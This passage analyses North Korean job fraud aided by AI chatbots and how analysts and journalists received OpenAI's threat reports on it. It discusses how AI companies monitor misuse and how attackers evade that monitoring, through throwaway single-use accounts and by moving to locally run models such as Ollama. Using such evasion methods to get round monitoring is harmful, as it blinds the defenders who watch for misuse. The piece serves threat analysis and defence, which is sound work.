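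A capability gain would raise the success rate. A worker who can't pass an interview unaided will get no job from 20 applications written by hand or from 120 written with AI, so the time saved doesn't help until AI also helps with the interview. Detecting a capability gain would require comparing how the same worker, or similar workers, did with and without AI.

Wages also depend on how long each job lasts. Suppose AI also helps workers keep each job for an average of nine months after the flood, up from six months when they worked by hand before it. Then 0.24 jobs bring in about 2.2 months of wages, compared with 1.2 months from the original 0.2 jobs. Most of this 80% gain comes from keeping jobs longer.

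The published figures can't fill in this table. Recorded Future's 1,100 companies all received applications from one group of workers, but its ten or more employers are spread over several groups, so dividing one number by the other would not give a success rate. Recorded Future also has no comparison group of workers who applied without AI.

Account bans offer a rough test of whether the workers depend on AI. If the operators Anthropic banned couldn't work without Claude, some employers should have seen a developer's output collapse on the day of the ban. Anthropic has not reported any such case, but a banned worker could have kept working by opening a ChatGPT account the same afternoon.

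## How outside analysts received the reports

Most outside commentators on OpenAI's reports treat the job fraud as one item in a long list of abuses. Journalists gave it more attention than security analysts did, but some conveyed more of OpenAI's caution than others.

### Which caveats survived

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says it banned accounts potentially linked to N. Korea*, a Yonhap news agency story from February 2025, stayed close to OpenAI's wording, while Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud*, from June, followed it less closely. The stories cover different reports, but OpenAI attached nearly the same caveats to both reports.

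| OpenAI's caveat | The Korea Times, February | Axios, June |
|---|---|---|
| The link to North Korea is uncertain | Kept, with "potentially" in the headline | "Linked" in the headline, "appear to be tied" in the text |
| The users' locations are unknown | Quoted in full | Not known "precisely" |
| Their nationalities are unknown | Quoted in full | Left out |
| The activity may not be fraud | Kept | Left out |
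| The effect is unknown | Left out | Kept |

The word "precisely" suggests that OpenAI knew roughly where the users were, and it had reported signs of operators in Africa.

Axios also misreported the February findings, writing that OpenAI had then "only seen evidence of AI being used to build fake identities". The February users had also sought help with interviews and with the jobs themselves. Axios called the automation and outsourcing in June "a sign of operational maturity", but its mistake about February makes the change look much bigger than it was.

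Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* quoted OpenAI's caveat about locations and nationalities, but its headline claimed that use was rising. OpenAI's February case study gives no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show whether use rose. In October, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* called the Korean-language hacking accounts "likely tied to North Korea" but noted that OpenAI had not formally attributed them.

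### Easier to catch, or easy to evade?

CSO Online's *Is attacker laziness enabled by genAI shortcuts making them easier to catch?* collected the views of three industry analysts on the June report. They judged the report as a whole, and eight of its ten case studies concern influence campaigns or hacking. None discussed the job fraud separately.

Avivah Litan of the technology advisory firm Gartner thought OpenAI's measures came off as a "PR marketing move". Litan argued that OpenAI acts only after somebody has misused a model, and that its monitoring takes too much human work to scale. The monitoring also covers only OpenAI's own models, and Litan thought attackers could evade it fairly easily.

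Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group, another advisory firm, was more impressed. Attackers had put entire workflows into ChatGPT, so OpenAI could watch them almost in real time and warn other companies. Roberts thought AI misuse was "mostly efficiency gain, not capability gain", so established defences still worked. The only advice on hiring was that employers should have people check résumés.

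A case from the June report bears on both views. According to OpenAI, a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about a small improvement to the code before abandoning the account. Litan had worried about this kind of evasion, but it failed here. The developer also pasted in code and error messages that revealed information about the servers behind the malware, and OpenAI then worked with the site hosting the malware to take it down.

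OpenAI can only report on the people it catches, so its reports will make attackers look easy to catch, no matter how many got away.

The job fraud gives Litan more support. Some of the users already appeared to have jobs by the time OpenAI banned the February accounts, so the bans came too late to stop them from being hired. By June OpenAI was banning accounts for similar activity again. Litan is right that OpenAI covers only its own models, but it is hard to fault the company for that. The June report also directs readers to threat reports by Google and Anthropic.

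Roberts's point about efficiency is hard to apply to the job fraud because it relies on a finding of no novel capabilities, and in the June report that finding comes from a case about China-linked hackers. Roberts also credited OpenAI with acting before campaigns got past "Category 2 impact", but that rating applies only to influence campaigns.

The third analyst, Will Townsend of Moor Insights & Strategy, praised OpenAI for protecting its models against "poisoning", though none of the ten case studies is about poisoning in the usual sense of planting harmful material in a model's training data.

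After the October report, IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) quoted Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble.ai. Ahmed argued that banned users move to other companies' models, so restricting any one model is not enough without separate detection tools. Resemble.ai sells such tools, but OpenAI had given an example of such a move when it linked an influence campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 to an actor whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

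### Locally run models

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that reports like OpenAI's offer only a "brief window" into how attackers use AI. He wrote that the models hadn't been good enough for these purposes a year earlier, and predicted that in another year attackers would run models on their own computers, where AI companies couldn't watch them.

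Some people were already trying this when Schneier wrote, and OpenAI knew because those people had asked ChatGPT for help. In the Chinese surveillance case that OpenAI reported in February 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help debug code that relied on a small version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model. The code ran Llama through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the code.

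The best evidence about North Koreans running models locally came in August 2026 from Genians, a South Korean security firm. It concerns Kimsuky, an espionage group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet and that is distinct from the IT workers. Genians spent months studying logs from servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers, and found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. Ollama had left key files that it creates only when first launched, so Kimsuky had run it. GPT4All had left the kind of database it builds when a user gives it documents to search.

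Schneier's forecast therefore came partly true on time for at least one North Korean group. But in the same logs, an operator typed a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky was training its own models, and judged that it was still learning how to build existing ones into its attacks.

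Since 2024, OpenAI had been closing accounts it associated with Kimsuky. This gave the group good reason to leave ChatGPT, but at least one of its operators evidently kept using it.

Some coverage made the change sound more complete than it was. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported that Kimsuky used local tools to evade monitoring, but left out the question to ChatGPT. Genians had written only that local models reduce the risk of exposure and so would appeal to such a group. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, a pseudonymous commentator, cyberwarrior76, wrote that local models remove the AI companies' view "entirely". This is true of work done locally, but OpenAI can still see what a group asks ChatGPT.

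A second report, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, examined documents that Kimsuky's malware opened in August 2026 to make victims think they had clicked on a normal file. The metadata of some named an AI coding agent, opencode, and some of the text still contained placeholders such as "(temporary value)". Traces like these show that a group uses AI, but not whether the model ran locally or on a company's servers, where the company might have noticed the activity.

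It is unclear whether the IT workers will follow malware authors in switching to models that run on their own computers. They have less reason to hide than malware authors do, because a request for a cover letter looks innocent, but a small model on a laptop can easily write one. Workers who depend on a chatbot for programming, as Anthropic thinks some do, would lose more by switching to a weaker model.

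If the workers did switch, investigators would still have ways to watch them that don't depend on OpenAI's logs. Genians learned from Kimsuky's own servers what the group had asked ChatGPT, and Recorded Future learned about the workers' use of it from interview recordings.

### The missing indicators

Security teams often want a threat report to include indicators of compromise (IOCs). In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign, but it published no IOCs. The Stack, a technology news site, collected complaints about the report. One consultant wrote that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC" and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A security specialist who goes by djnn complained that it had no domains or file fingerprints and that outsiders could verify very little of it. The Stack contrasted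 it with a report from the security firm Volexity the month before, which included IOCs.

The complaint also applies to OpenAI's job-fraud case studies, neither of which lists a domain, network address or file fingerprint, though they do name some tools. The February users had internet phone numbers that mostly appeared to be in the United States. The people in the June case looked into Tailscale, which links computers in a private network, and into OBS Studio and vdo.ninja, which can feed video into a call. Many honest employees use the same software, so finding Tailscale on a laptop is weak evidence of fraud.

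Job fraud doesn't require malware, so there may have been no files to fingerprint. More useful traces would be the personas' names, email addresses, phone numbers and profile pages. OpenAI very probably saw some of these, since people were using ChatGPT to write résumés. One reason to withhold them is that some personas use a real person's stolen name. Another is that a worker can drop an email address the day it becomes public.

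Other investigators publish such details, and OpenAI sometimes does too. Its February report included the web address of a covert campaign around Ghana's presidential election, and Genians listed 18 email addresses in its August report on Kimsuky.

The nearest thing to a reply from OpenAI is its statement, in both job-fraud cases, that it shared "insights" with industry peers and the authorities. In its October hacking cases, it wrote more specifically that it had shared "relevant indicators" with partners. The insights may have included names and addresses, but there is no way to tell. A small company hiring a remote programmer is probably not one of those industry peers, so it has to rely on the public report.

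*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, defends threat reports by AI companies and names OpenAI's series as an example. It concedes that the reports are marketing, meant to make businesses trust AI. But it argues that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, and that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will miss useful information. It also objects to holding OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standard as the top security vendors.

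Publishing descriptions without indicators is defensible, because an employer who reads that ChatGPT users invented referees can start checking references by calling the referee's supposed company on its main number.

Forrester's argument doesn't address djnn's point about verification, which matters a good deal for the job fraud. Without names or addresses, outsiders can't check how well the ChatGPT users match the North Korean scheme. If OpenAI had published even a few personas, Recorded Future could have compared them with its own list. An email address that appeared in both would probably have been better evidence than many similar résumés.

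### Specialists on North Korea

The analysts who commented on OpenAI's reports work in security or technology. Specialists on North Korea have published very little about the reports' job-fraud case studies, though some have written about North Korean IT workers' use of AI more generally.

*North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), published by 38 North, a site that analyzes North Korea, describes a "clear intent" to use AI to raise revenue and get into more companies. It also dates a rise in the active use of deepfakes to the third quarter of 2025, a change that OpenAI's reports don't cover. North Korean operators had at first gotten past online identity checks by manipulating the photos they submitted, without deepfakes.

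That was shortly after OpenAI reported that core operators were asking about ways to feed video into a call. OpenAI did not mention deepfakes in either job-fraud case. The timing suggests the operators may have been preparing to use them, but the same tools can carry ordinary video.
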